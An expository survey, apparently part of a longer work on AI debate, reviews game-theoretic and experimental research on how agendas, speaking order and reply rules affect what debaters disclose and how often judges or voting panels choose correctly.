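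After hearing all three arguments, the third voter is equally likely to want each of the four options. If the debaters have quadratic loss, full disclosure is worth −0.333 to the left debater and −0.297 to the right debater. Both would rather have 1/2 for certain, which is worth −0.25 to each.

Suppose the panel votes first on 1/2 against 4/7, then adds 1/7, and finally adds 6/7. The extreme options come up in the last two votes, with no debate between those votes. Anyone who speaks while 1/7 is available also risks or invites a move to 6/7. Neither debater wants to speak first, so the panel chooses 1/2 without hearing any arguments.

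Now suppose the panel votes first on 1/7 against 4/7, then brings in 1/2, and finally 6/7. If nobody speaks before the first vote, 1/7 loses. The right debater can then safely speak in the second debate, because the furthest left the panel can go is 1/2. He would like to make two arguments and stop there. The left debater speaks before him, and her best move is to make all three, which leaves her with −0.390. But if she makes all three in the first debate, while the panel can still choose 1/7, she gets −0.333. She does so, and the panel votes fully informed. (The draft again uses coin-toss odds for the final outcomes, but the correct odds lead to the same conclusion.)

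The voters, options, arguments and speaking order are identical in the two cases. Hafer and Landa conclude in Remark 3.2 that when debate is allowed before some votes but not others, the likely outcome can depend on the agenda. In the standard theory of voting, by contrast, voters already know what they want, and a Condorcet winner wins whatever the order of the votes. Hafer and Landa's model also always has a Condorcet winner, but the winner can change as voters learn more, and the panel may already have eliminated the new one.

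Whoever sets the agenda under such a schedule therefore has some control over what voters hear, even without the power to restrict speech. Hafer and Landa believe that the debate rule can matter here too, but they say in a footnote to the draft that they have yet to add that part of the argument.

### More information, but not always a better choice

Hafer and Landa show in Remark 3.1 that, for given preferences and options, the most informative equilibrium that any agenda and debate rule can produce under single-debate voting is never more informative than the best equilibrium under open-debate voting. It is sometimes less informative, as in their example with options at 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 and a single argument.

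They offer this remark to answer a question about welfare, but it compares only how much the voters learn. Hearing about the leases does not benefit a panel of three on average, and it makes a panel of five worse off. On the panel of five, each member's expected squared distance from the chosen program rises from 0.083 to 0.090, because she is more likely to be outvoted than on a panel of three.

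Hafer and Landa also compare voting in stages with a single plurality vote, in which the option with the most votes wins. In their example, seven voters choose among 1/7, 1/2 and 6/7. At first, two favour 1/7, three favour 1/2 and two favour 6/7. Only two voters can still change sides, and they are placed so that new arguments are as likely to give the election to 1/7 as to 6/7. Both debaters prefer to leave 1/2 in the lead, so neither speaks. With only one vote, nobody can threaten to reopen the debate after an option has been eliminated. Pairwise votes with open debate make that threat possible, and by Theorem 3.3 they can produce full revelation in the first debate with the same seven voters.

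### What can still delay disclosure

By Theorem 3.3, a fully revealing equilibrium exists, but debaters may end up in a different one. Suppose a single judge chooses first between Cautious and Fast, then between the winner and Thorough. If she has heard nothing about the leases, she prefers Cautious to Fast. But she knows that they will come up before her final choice and that she will then want either Fast or Thorough. A strategic judge therefore votes for Fast to keep both options available. The debaters face an even chance of Fast or Thorough whether they raise the leases in the first debate or the second, so disclosing at once and waiting are both equilibria.

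Here the delay does no harm, because the judge keeps the options she may want. Delay can do more harm when voters are indifferent at the first vote. In the original agenda, the left debater speaks early because she expects the panel to advance Thorough if it hears nothing. Suppose the panel would instead toss a coin between Fast and Thorough. Each debater then has an even chance of being the one who benefits from waiting. Silence in the first debate gives each an expected payoff of −0.264, the average of −0.347 and −0.181, while disclosure gives −0.278. Both therefore wait, and the panel eliminates Fast or Thorough before it learns which of them it wants.

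Hafer and Landa reply that an indifferent voter can credibly commit to one option because she loses nothing by voting for it. They add that she will want to commit because doing so gets her the information sooner. This is true of a single judge. But in a panel of three whose members all start at 1/2, early disclosure is no better for them on average than disclosure before the second vote. In a panel of five, each member does slightly better with late disclosure. Such voters can still vote as the theorem requires, but they have no particular reason to. If the panel leans even slightly towards one option, as the legislature does in the tax example, no commitment is necessary.

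Early disclosure also requires that the debaters be on opposite sides and that each be able to make every argument. Suppose only the right debater knows about the leases, and the panel will advance Thorough if it hears nothing. He gets −0.181 by waiting and −0.278 by speaking at once, so he waits until Fast has been eliminated. The left debater would gain from early disclosure, but she doesn't know about the leases. If both debaters wanted the outcome as far right as possible, both would wait. In either case, open-debate voting would still bring out the leases before the last vote, but too late for a panel that turned out to want Fast.

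Hafer and Landa relax some of their other assumptions, mostly in brief remarks without full proofs. They say the results still hold if the debaters also vote, if they don't know each other's ideal points, if they haven't settled which arguments they find persuasive themselves, or if the panel needs more than a simple majority to decide. They also expect the results to hold if voters fail to learn from arguments that don't convince them. In a laboratory study, though, Dickson, Hafer and Landa (2015) found that debate rules affected speakers' willingness to argue, but only when listeners could not learn from unpersuasive arguments.

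Landa (2020) still listed "Majoritarian Debate", a paper with Hafer that appears to be the same project, as a working paper in his curriculum vitae nearly five years after the date of the draft. Readers can check the worked examples by hand, and these support the central idea that a debater may speak early to save an option she would otherwise lose. The claim that this works under every debate rule depends on the unfinished proof for debates with a fixed number of turns.

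## Does it matter whether debaters speak in turn or at the same time?

When the judge makes only one decision, the debaters cannot argue again after losing an option, so they don't have the incentive that a debate before every vote creates. The order of speech can still matter, because a debater who has heard the other side can tailor a reply to what they said. Whether this helps the judge depends mainly on whether the judge can check what the debaters say and how much of it the judge has time to hear.

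### Five reports and time to read two

Suppose the firm has narrowed its choice to Fast and Thorough. Five departments have tried both programs, and each has written a report stating its preference. The judge wants the program that most departments prefer but has time to read only two reports. Both debaters have read all five. One wants Fast to win and the other wants Thorough, regardless of which program the departments prefer.

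Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, analysed an abstract version of this problem, with five "aspects" in place of the departments. Each aspect supports one option or the other, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible states, all of which count equally. A debater can show the judge only reports that favour their own program, and cannot forge them.

With three reports, the judge could always choose correctly by asking Fast's debater for three in favour of Fast, and choosing Thorough if she couldn't produce them. With only two, no rule is right in every state, so full revelation is impossible. The obstacle here is the debaters' lack of time. Unlike those in Hafer and Landa's model, they have directly opposed interests and no compromise to protect.

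The judge announces a persuasion rule, and the debaters then argue as well as they can under it. A *mistake* is a state in which the wrong program wins. A state in which each program wins half the time counts as half a mistake. Glazer and Rubinstein calculated the fewest mistakes possible under each of three formats.

| Format | Fewest mistakes in 32 states | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
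| One debater shows two reports | 4 | 12.5% |
| Both show one report at the same time | 5 | 15.6% |
| One shows a report, then the other replies with one | 3 | 9.4% |

If only Fast's debater speaks, the judge could accept any two reports in favour of Fast. That rule leads to ten mistakes, one for each state in which exactly two departments prefer Fast. A stricter rule puts departments 1, 2 and 3 in one group and departments 4 and 5 in another, and requires both reports to come from the same group. When three or more departments prefer Fast, at least two of them are in the same group, so Fast never loses when it should win. It wins when it should lose only in the four states where exactly two departments prefer it and they are in the same group.

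### What the second speaker gains by listening

When the debaters speak in turn, the judge can do better still with the following rule. Fast's debater goes first.

| Fast's debater shows the report from | Thorough wins only if the reply is the report from |
|---|---|
| Department 1 | Department 2 |
| Department 2 | Department 3 or 5 |
| Department 3 | Department 4 |
| Department 4 | Department 2 or 5 |
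| Department 5 | Department 1 or 4 |

Suppose departments 2, 3 and 5 prefer Fast. Fast's debater shows report 2. Only report 3 or report 5 would defeat it, and both favour Fast, so Thorough's debater has no winning reply and Fast wins, as it should. Fast's debater had to choose carefully, because Thorough's debater could have answered report 3 with report 4, and report 5 with either of his reports.

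Now suppose that only departments 1 and 2 prefer Fast. Fast's debater shows report 1. The only winning reply is report 2, which Thorough's debater doesn't have, so Fast wins even though three departments prefer Thorough. The same thing happens when only departments 3 and 4 prefer Fast. The third mistake is that Fast loses when departments 1, 3 and 5 prefer it, because Thorough's debater can answer any of their reports. All three mistakes occur when the departments split three to two.

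No rule that has two debaters speak in turn makes fewer mistakes. Under any such rule, certain replies would defeat each report that Fast's debater might show. She wins with a report only if every department whose report could serve as one of those replies also prefers Fast. Each department therefore forms a group with the departments whose reports would defeat its own, and Fast wins exactly when every department in at least one of the five groups prefers it.

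A group of two departments causes one mistake, in the state where only those two prefer Fast. But there are ten states in which exactly three departments prefer Fast, and the groups have to identify as many of them as possible. A group of two identifies three of these states and a group of three identifies only one. Two groups of two and three groups of three identify nine at most, which leaves one mistake to add to the two. With fewer groups of two, more states go unidentified. With three or more, there are already three mistakes. (A group of one would cause at least five.)

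The judge could use the same table while having both debaters speak at once. Suppose only departments 1 and 3 prefer Fast. When the debaters speak in turn, the second can answer 1 with 2, or 3 with 4, and Thorough wins. When they speak at once, that debater has to guess which report is coming, and Fast wins half the time. The same problem arises in four other states. Guessing helps the judge in the state where departments 1, 3 and 5 prefer Fast, because Fast now wins half the time instead of never. Speaking in turn gives 3 mistakes, and guessing adds half a mistake in each of five states and removes half a mistake in one, so the expected number is 3 + 5 × ½ − ½ = 5. This is the fewest that any simultaneous rule can achieve. The two extra mistakes come entirely from guessing, since the table hasn't changed.

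This assumes that the judge applies the table and does not simply favour whoever spoke last, as some language-model judges do.

### Why a good answer to one argument is a poor answer to another

All five reports carry equal weight, but according to the table, report 2 defeats report 1 and does not defeat report 3. This is because the two replies imply different things about the reports that the debater did not show.

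When Fast's debater shows report 1, everyone knows that Thorough's debater would answer with report 2 if he could. If he answers with report 3, the judge can conclude that department 2 also prefers Fast. Fast then has a majority unless departments 4 and 5 both prefer Thorough, so the chance that Fast is the right choice is 3/4. If he answers with report 2, that chance falls to 1/5. In this case, the judge also learns from the choice made by Fast's debater, who would have shown a report that Thorough's debater couldn't answer if she had one.

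Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule violates what they call the *debate consistency principle*, which says roughly that of any two reports, one should be a good answer to the other. For example, neither report 1 nor report 3 defeats the other, so whoever speaks first wins. A rule with only three mistakes has at most eight winning replies in its table, but five departments make ten pairs, so there must be at least two pairs in which neither report defeats the other.

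People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. The opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply with evidence of improvement in only one of Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels. Half chose Manila. In another group of 62 students, whose opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% chose Brussels. The distance between the cities has no bearing on the question, but listeners may take a reply about a distant city as an admission that the debater had no evidence from a nearer one. Glazer and Rubinstein say that more experiments are needed.

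A judge who relies on such natural associations may lose the advantage of sequential speech. Suppose the judge requires the second speaker to answer a Far East city with another Far East city, and any other city with one outside the Far East. The judge then makes seven mistakes, but would make only four by letting one debater speak and requiring two cities from the same group.

The judge must also keep to the rule after hearing the arguments. Glazer and Rubinstein show in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* that the table meets this condition. For example, it awards the win to Fast when report 3 answers report 1, and a judge who works out that Fast should win with probability 3/4 will agree. But the original paper also describes a simpler equilibrium, in which the debaters show the lowest-numbered reports they can and the judge infers that any department they skip is on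 the other side. The judge then makes seven mistakes. Speaking in turn therefore reduces the mistakes to three only if the debaters also expect the judge to use the better rule.

### How much depends on the cap

If debaters may make claims without proving them, the judge can always reach the right decision by reading at most one report. Fast's debater names three departments that she says prefer Fast, and Thorough's debater wins if he can show a report from one of them that contradicts her. Thorough's debater must speak second, because he needs to hear the three names before choosing which one to dispute. Glazer and Rubinstein set this format aside because they wanted to study how arguments relate to counterarguments, but it is closer than their main model to the AI protocols in which one debater picks one of the other's claims to dispute.

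Speaking in turn can also affect which kind of option wins. *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* (Blanchenay, 2010) summarises a model by Levy and Razin in which debaters spend effort to win two slots of a listener's attention. The simple option can be explained in one slot, while the complicated option needs both. If the debaters compete for one slot at a time, the simple option always wins, because the other side expects the fight for the second slot to take a lot of effort and so never competes for the first. If they compete for both slots at once, the simple option wins only three times in four. When the listener has more time and is likely enough to prefer the complicated option after hearing both, speaking in turn favours the complicated option.

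The case for speaking in turn is weaker if there is no limit on what the judge can take in. With two options and opposed debaters, Hafer and Landa's first theorem gives full revelation whether the debaters speak in turn or at the same time. In *Sequential Persuasion*, Li and Norman (2019) studied a more general setting, in which several senders try to influence a decision by choosing what information to produce. They found that sequential persuasion is never more informative than simultaneous persuasion, and is always less informative when there are only two possible states of the world. They also found that letting each sender move once is as good as letting them move repeatedly, except for the sender who goes first.

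Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, likewise found that full disclosure is possible when debaters speak at the same time but generally not when they speak in turn. In the lease example, with Cautious back among the options, both debaters prefer silence. If they speak at the same time, they may still both mention the leases because each expects the other to. If they speak in turn and the first says nothing, the second knows the leases are still secret and can stay silent too.

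This advantage of simultaneous speech is fragile because the equilibrium relies on dominated strategies, which Hafer and Landa rule out. Hu and Sobel have a similar doubt, since full disclosure goes against the senders' interests. They find that when all senders can disclose the same things, only the senders' favourite equilibrium survives the repeated removal of dominated strategies.

### When nobody can check the claims

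So far the speakers' arguments have been verifiable. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for claims that speakers can make freely and the listener cannot check. The results on speaking order disagree when the speakers use cheap talk.

*Interested Experts and Policy Advice* (Austen-Smith, 1993) studies a legislature advised by two parties whose preferences lie on either side of its own. Each party has its own information about the policy's effects. According to Blanchenay's summary, hearing the parties in sequence makes more informative equilibria possible than hearing them at the same time.

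Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied two experts who know the relevant fact exactly but each want a different decision from the decision maker's. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Even with opposite biases, the decision maker doesn't learn everything when each expert speaks once in turn, but can learn everything if the debate allows a rebuttal. When two experts contradict each other and neither can prove anything, the decision maker knows that one of them is wrong but not which. A further statement gives the decision maker more information for judging between them. In the five-report problem, by contrast, one reply was enough because the judge could verify it by reading it.

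In *Deliberation Rules and Voting* (Van Weelden, 2008), speaking in turn makes truthful communication harder. The speakers are voters who share information before they vote. Most earlier models had voters send their messages simultaneously, and even then truthfulness was hard to achieve. For example, *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) argued that voters share all their information only if they are uncertain about one another's preferences. Van Weelden shows that under any voting rule, voters who speak in turn can communicate truthfully only if they would all agree on the best outcome whatever the facts turned out to be.

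The last speaker's position suggests why. If everyone before her has been truthful, all the facts but one have been disclosed, and only she knows that one. If she wants a different outcome from the others, she can tell whether a lie would bring it about. If they all spoke at the same time, she would have to decide whether to lie without knowing if it would help her or backfire.

| Work | Can the listener check the claims? | Who decides? | Effect of speaking in turn |
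|---|---|---|---|
| Glazer and Rubinstein | Yes, but only two of them | A judge | Fewer mistakes |
| Li and Norman | Yes, without a limit | A decision maker | Never more informative |
| Austen-Smith | No | A legislature taking advice | More informative |
| Krishna and Morgan | No | A decision maker taking advice | Full revelation only with a rebuttal |
| Van Weelden | No | The speakers themselves | Truthfulness is harder |

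The second speaker always knows more. This helps her pick the most telling evidence when arguments are verifiable and limited in number, but with cheap talk it also helps her pick the most useful lie. Whether the listener still gains depends largely on whether anyone can contradict her. Krishna and Morgan's experts know the same fact and want opposite things, so each can expose the other, but nobody can do this to a voter who alone holds her information. The papers also apply different standards. Austen-Smith asks whether the legislature learns more, while Van Weelden asks whether voters reveal everything, which is much harder to achieve.

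### Groups that want the right answer

Speaking order can matter even when all the speakers want the truth and none can lie. *Deliberation as Evidence Disclosure* (Chingoma and Haret, 2023) models a group in which each member holds some of the evidence and supports the option backed by the most evidence they have seen. The best option is the one with the most evidence overall. Members disclose evidence only to change the group's choice, so nobody speaks for an option that is already winning.

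Suppose five people hold one test result each. Three of the results favour Thorough and two favour Fast. In one protocol, they take turns naming their choice, and each may disclose their result if they disagree with the option in the lead. If Thorough's supporters go first, they see Thorough winning and disclose nothing. Fast's supporters then disclose their results. Everyone has now seen two results for Fast and at most one for Thorough, so the group unanimously chooses Fast. If they speak in the reverse order, Thorough wins.

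Simultaneous disclosure can fail for the same reason. Suppose the first person holds one result for Thorough, the second holds two for Thorough, and the third holds two for Fast. Thorough leads at first, so only the third person has a reason to disclose. After they do, the first person switches to Fast, the second is undecided, and Fast wins. The second person could still make Thorough win by disclosing their two results. Chingoma and Haret call members *lazy* if they disclose only for an option they strictly prefer to the current winner, and *keen* if they also disclose for one they think is just as good. The second person now thinks the two options are equally good, so they would disclose only if they were keen.

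With two options and no undecided members, the organiser can guarantee the right result in the turn-taking protocol by letting supporters of the worse option speak first, but must already know which option is worse. Another protocol uses a running tally, and members pass when they are content with the leading option. With two options and keen members, it leads to the right choice whatever the speaking order, as long as the members together hold all the evidence and no two hold the same piece. Neither side can get more than one item of evidence ahead. This guarantee fails with lazy members or with three or more options.

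Chingoma and Haret's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speaking in turn, because their simultaneous speakers disclose everything they have for an option, while their sequential speakers disclose one item at a time. For lazy members, all three protocols are certain to succeed only if the ratio of evidence for the best option to evidence for the runner-up is at least the number of people in the group. If the runner-up has 30 items, a group of ten needs at least 300 for the best option. In simulations, though, 90 were nearly always enough when the evidence for both options was spread similarly across the group. The protocols did worse when a few people held most of the evidence for the runner-up.

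### Can one exchange do the work of many?

A judge who can commit to a rule in advance can, in principle, turn any multi-round debate into a single simultaneous exchange. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, point out that game theorists routinely do this. Each debater submits a complete plan for what to say in every situation that could arise, and the judge compares the plans and picks a winner.

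The drawback is that the problem becomes much larger. In the five-report problem, Thorough's debater would have to say in advance how to answer each of the five reports, with four possible answers to each. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 plans in place of five reports, even though the debate has only one reply. The number grows very quickly with further rounds.

The conversion also works less well in reverse. In a live debate, the judge hears only the reply a debater gives, not the replies they would have given to other arguments. A judge in a real debate therefore can't apply a rule that rewards one plan over another because of those unspoken replies, though such a rule is possible in theory. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how well a judge can do under that restriction.

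Heckett and Conitzer prove that even for a single exchange, deciding whether an error-free rule exists is *NP-complete*, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Checking how often a given rule fails is much easier, because the time it takes grows only polynomially with the size of the game's description. But for a long debate, that description may be too big to write down.

A judge may not need a perfect rule if one side has many more arguments. In Heckett and Conitzer's example, a politician asks two economists whether raising the minimum wage has tended to help or harm productivity. Each must submit four historical examples. One economist has 32 to choose from and the other has 8. Both can supply four, so the politician can't tell from the examples alone which economist has more.

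The politician can learn more by announcing a preference for something irrelevant, such as countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples is more likely to have one that fits. Heckett and Conitzer apply this idea to sets of four examples. One economist can form 35,960 such sets and the other only 70. The politician ranks all possible sets at random, announces the ranking and chooses whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The wrong economist then wins with probability 70 / (70 + 35,960), or about 0.2%.

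If each economist also knows which examples the other has, a more elaborate rule brings the error below 0.01%. In general, when both sides know what the other could say, the error falls faster than any power of the ratio between their numbers of arguments. When they don't, the error falls roughly in proportion to that ratio, and in some games no rule can do better. The politician's elaborate rule would need a table with about 65 million rows and as many columns, so it shows what is possible but is impractical.

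These results suggest that rounds matter most when the contest is close or when debaters cannot submit complete plans. Both are true in the five-report problem, since the rightful winner may have only three reports against two, and a single report is much less than a plan. One exchange of full plans would reduce the judge's mistakes to three, but with one report each, the judge needs a second turn to do this.

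The low error rates also assume that the rightful winner has more arguments, but the opposite can be true when there is a decisive flaw. The proposer of the faulty date program may have far more correct results to show than the critic has failures, so a random ranking would tend to favour the faulty program. The judge can avoid this by keeping the earlier rule that a single failure is enough to reject the program. That rule needs only one exchange, unless the proposer can dispute whether the failure matters. The judge must then also hear the critic's answer, either in a later turn or in a plan the critic wrote in anticipation of the reply.

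## When do debaters stay silent even though they may speak again?

A later turn helps the judge only if someone uses it. Under Hafer and Landa's open-debate voting, a debater speaks early because a vote is about to eliminate an option she may want. Without that pressure, the prospect of more turns can discourage debaters from speaking at all. An interim result can also end a debate early, either because one side gives up or because everyone agrees before the important evidence comes out.

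### An argument that invites a reply

Dickson and colleagues studied debates in which two speakers address listeners, who then each make their own choice. In the laboratory version, a listener picks a number from 0 to 10. One debater wants her to pick 0 and the other wants 10. Her best choice is either 0 or 10, with equal probability, but she doesn't know which.

Each debater has one argument. If it suits the listener, it convinces her and she learns her best choice. If it doesn't, what she learns depends on whether she can tell which side it supports. If she knows that an argument for 0 has failed to convince her, she can conclude her best choice is 10. But if the argument is a vague appeal to "our values", she may learn only that it didn't convince her.

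Everyone earns 100 tokens minus the square of the distance between the listener's choice and their own ideal. A listener who has learned nothing does best by choosing 5, which earns each debater 75 tokens. If she has learned her best choice, one debater earns 100 tokens and the other earns none, an average of 50 each. The table shows the debaters' expected earnings.

| Who speaks | She learns nothing from an unconvincing argument | She learns her best choice from it |
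|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75 each | 75 each |
| One debater | 87.5 for the speaker, 37.5 for the other | 50 each |
| Both | 50 each | 50 each |

If the listener can learn from an unconvincing argument, speaking is never worthwhile for a debater, because it is as likely to push her to the opposite extreme as to win her over.

If the listener can't, each debater gains by speaking, whatever the other does. So when debaters must choose at the same time, both speak, and the listener learns her best choice. They each get 50, but would have got 75 if both had stayed silent.

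The outcome changes if the debaters speak in turn and the debate stays open for as long as anyone wants to continue. Suppose the debater who favours 0 speaks first. If she convinces the listener, her opponent can't change the result. If she doesn't, he knows that his own argument will succeed, so he makes it and the listener chooses 10. Speaking first is therefore worth only 50, while silence is worth 75, so neither debater speaks.

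Dickson and colleagues prove that, in their model, debaters never make any arguments in this kind of open-ended debate, however much or little listeners learn from arguments that fail. The right to reply keeps both debaters quiet, even though neither ever uses it.

A limit on replies can restore disclosure. If each debater has one turn, nobody can answer the last speaker. In the left-hand column of the table, the last speaker would speak even if the first stayed silent, because 87.5 is better than 75. The first speaker expects this and also speaks, because 50 is better than 37.5. Under other assumptions about what listeners learn, both debaters may stay silent in a debate with a fixed end, or only the last may speak.

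The two columns are extreme cases. Let *q* be the chance that an unconvinced listener recognises which side an argument supports, and suppose that she otherwise has no idea which side the speaker is on. A debater who speaks alone can then expect

50 + 37.5 × (1 − *q*)

This is less than 75 when *q* is greater than 1/3. Above that level, simultaneous debate has three equilibria unless *q* is exactly 1. In the first, both debaters speak, because a debater whose opponent is speaking does better by speaking too. In the second, both stay silent, which is the outcome they prefer. In the third, each speaks with a certain probability.

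None of this contradicts Hafer and Landa's Theorem 3.3, because these debates have only one judging stage, however many speech rounds they have.

### What people did in the laboratory

Dickson and colleagues tested these predictions on 165 people, almost all undergraduates, in ten sessions. In each of 20 rounds, a computer sorted the participants into groups of two debaters and a listener. The debaters either spoke at the same time or took turns until both passed in succession. In half the treatments, the listener could see which debater had sent an argument that failed to convince her, while in the rest she couldn't and so learned nothing from a failed argument.

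The open-ended debates differed slightly from the model. Each debater could send the argument only once, so that nobody could prolong a debate by repeating it.

The table shows how often debaters chose to argue. For open-ended debates, it counts only the first speaker's opening turn.

| Order of speech | Could listeners learn from unconvincing arguments? | Predicted | All rounds | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
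|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | No | 100% | 67.1% | 68.8% | 67.1% |
| In turn, open-ended | No | 0% | 34.7% | 51.3% | 20.0% |
| At once | Yes | 0% | 33.3% | 51.0% | 13.0% |
| In turn, open-ended | Yes | 0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 26.7% |

Debaters argued about twice as often in the one treatment where the model predicts they should. In the other three, they argued less as they gained experience. First speakers also had good reason to fear a reply. When listeners couldn't learn from unconvincing arguments, the second debater replied 90.0% of the time (54 of 60 cases) if the opening argument failed, but only 11.8% of the time (6 of 51) if it succeeded.

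The predictions were less accurate about how often debaters argued. Even where arguing was the better strategy, a third of debaters didn't argue, and many participants said afterwards that they had stayed silent out of fairness. In every treatment, if both debaters stay silent and the listener chooses 5, all three get 75 tokens. Fairness may also explain some of the silence in the other treatments, but because this payoff is the same in all of them, it doesn't easily explain why the rate of arguing depended so much on the rules.

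Listeners also learned less when debaters had more chances to speak, at least where unconvincing arguments were uninformative. In the last five rounds, they received enough information to identify their best choice in 65.9% of simultaneous debates and 42.5% of open-ended ones. Where unconvincing arguments were informative, open-ended debate did better (38.3%, compared with 24.0% for simultaneous debate), although the model predicts silence under both rules.

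Listeners usually learned from a failed argument when they could. When an argument convinced them, they picked their best choice 81.8% of the time (472 of 577 cases). When they heard only an unconvincing argument and knew who had sent it, they did so 77.1% of the time (37 of 48). The second figure comes from a small number of cases, and the experimenters had deliberately made the inference easy by allowing only two possible answers and identifying the sender on the screen.

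People may find it harder to stay silent outside the laboratory. In *Cognition and Strategy* (2008), a separate experiment by the same three researchers, some listeners drew no conclusion from arguments that failed to convince them. When these people became speakers, they argued too much because they didn't foresee that others might draw a conclusion from an unconvincing argument. Dickson and colleagues show that enough such people would make debate more informative when both sides speak at once. Their presence wouldn't help in an open-ended debate, where speakers fear the opponent's reply as well as the listener's reaction.

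### When the first result settles the contest

A debater may also stay silent because winning the rest of the debate would take too much effort, as in the model of competition for a listener's attention in Levy and Razin's *When do simple policies win?* (2012). Suppose the panel will take in only two points about Fast and Thorough. Fast's debater needs only one, that the program is quick. Thorough's debater needs both, to explain first that the firm handles leases running past 2100 and then that Fast miscounts them.

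The debaters compete for each slot in an *all-pay auction*. Each spends some effort, whoever spends more gets the slot, and neither gets the effort back. Blanchenay works through the two-slot case from Levy and Razin's 2010 version. Suppose winning the debate is worth 100 to either debater, and anyone who competes for a slot must spend at least 10.

Suppose first that the debaters find out who won the first slot before they compete for the second. If Fast's debater won it, the contest is over. If Thorough's debater won it, both debaters need the second slot, which is worth 100 to each. In equilibrium, each stays out 10% of the time and otherwise spends an amount drawn uniformly between 10 and 100. Each therefore spends 49.5 on average for a 49.5% chance of winning 100, so the expected profit is zero.

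Thorough's debater can foresee this. Reaching the second slot is worth nothing to her, so she has no reason to spend anything on the first. Fast's debater spends 10 and wins for certain. The panel never hears about the leases, even though Thorough's debater could have spoken twice.

If the debaters must bid for both slots at once, Fast's debater puts all his effort into one slot, chosen at random. Thorough's debater doesn't know which slot he has chosen, so she has to bid on both. When the minimum bid is negligible, she bids almost nothing on any given slot half the time. The rest of the time, she and Fast's debater are equally likely to win the slot he has chosen. Fast therefore wins with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = 3/4, and Thorough wins with probability 1/4.

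In the abstract of their 2010 working paper, Levy and Razin link the simple option's extra advantage in sequential debates to feedback about which message got across. Blanchenay explains that the interim result lets the debaters avoid a bidding war.

The result depends on Levy and Razin's assumption that each debater would rather see the other's option chosen than none at all. Without it, Thorough's debater would still compete for the second slot to stop Fast from winning, and the panel might choose neither program.

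But with more than three slots, Thorough wins more often than Fast in both formats if the panel is likely enough to prefer it after hearing both cases. Thorough does best in a sequential debate, because the debate then always continues until the panel has understood both programs. With simultaneous bids, there is always some chance that the panel won't understand the longer case. With exactly three slots, Fast keeps its advantage unless the panel is certain to prefer Thorough after hearing both cases.

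The published article's abstract gives similar conditions for the simple option's advantage to shrink. There must be fairly many slots, and complex policies must strongly persuade the decision maker. The abstract doesn't mention the comparison between sequential and simultaneous debate, which comes from the 2010 version.

Levy and Razin's model has no correct option, so a win for the simple option isn't necessarily a mistake. But it is one if the complicated case concerns a decisive flaw that takes two steps to explain.

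### When everyone agrees too soon

A group that wants the right answer can also fall silent too early. In Chingoma and Haret's examples, supporters of the leading option kept their evidence to themselves. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) extends that work by randomizing who starts with which evidence.

The model has *m* pieces of evidence, and more than half of them, *ℓ*, support the better option. Each juror draws *k* pieces at random, without seeing what the others have drawn, and favours the option that more of those pieces support. The group then takes a majority vote. Jurors who disagree with the result disclose all their evidence for their own side, everyone takes it into account, and the group votes again. This repeats until no juror who disagrees has anything new to disclose.

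Suppose 60 of 100 test results favour Thorough and 40 favour Fast. The group is very large, and each juror has seen 39 results. Most jurors initially favour Thorough, so the first vote is correct. Fast's supporters then disclose their evidence. No one of them has seen all 40 results in Fast's favour, but together they almost certainly have.

Every juror now knows of 40 results for Fast, and none can know of more than 39 for Thorough, so the next vote is unanimous for Fast. Between them, the jurors may still know all 60 results for Thorough. But nobody disagrees with the decision any more, so nobody has a reason to mention those results, and the jurors would learn nothing from further rounds.

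If each juror has seen 61 results, the first disclosure still turns the majority towards Fast. But a small minority have seen more than 40 results for Thorough and don't change their minds. They now disagree with the majority, so they disclose their evidence. In a large enough group, they have all 60 results between them, and the next vote is unanimous for Thorough.

Bauer and Haret's Theorem 1 gives the conditions for each outcome when *k* is odd, which ensures that no juror starts out undecided. The probability that its predictions hold approaches 1 as the group grows.

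| Evidence each juror starts with | With 60 results against 40 | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| *k* ≤ *m* − *ℓ* | 39 or fewer | Wrong, after one round of disclosure |
| *m* − *ℓ* < *k* < *m*(*m* − *ℓ* − 1)/*ℓ* | 41 to 63 | Right, after two rounds |
| *k* > *m*(*m* − *ℓ* + 1)/*ℓ* | 69 or more | Right, after one round at most |

The theorem doesn't cover the narrow gap between the last two rows, which here contains 65 and 67.

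A cap on replies harms the decision in the middle row. If the chair ends the discussion after one round, the group chooses Fast, although a second round would have corrected the mistake. Bauer and Haret compare such a cap to Google Maps, where a business can reply to a customer's review but the customer can't answer the reply. They prefer the practice of most computer science conferences, where reviewers can reply to one another as often as they need.

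More rounds don't help in the case shown in the top row, which Bauer and Haret suspect is the more realistic one. To avoid that case in the example, each juror would have to see more than 40 of the 100 results before forming a first opinion. The closer the contest, the more results each juror would have to see. If the results were split 51 to 49, each would have to see more than 49.

In simulations, small values of *k* sometimes led to better decisions when evidence for the better option was a little harder to find. Its supporters then started out in the minority, so they disclosed their evidence first, which usually decided the outcome. When the better option starts in the lead, its supporters see no need to speak until they have changed their minds.

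Bauer and Haret acknowledge that their jurors never act strategically and never reject evidence. The jurors also never disclose evidence against their current opinion, which makes the failure possible. An advocate assigned to defend Thorough would still have a reason to disclose the 60 results after a unanimous vote for Fast.

### When language models see one another's verdicts

Panels of language models can also reach agreement before they have dealt with a flaw. In these panels, each model both argues and votes, none has to defend a particular answer, and none earns a reward for exposing another's mistake. The panels are therefore a less direct test of AI debate than experiments with opposed debaters and a separate judge, but they show what can happen to dissent when a group votes, discusses and votes again.

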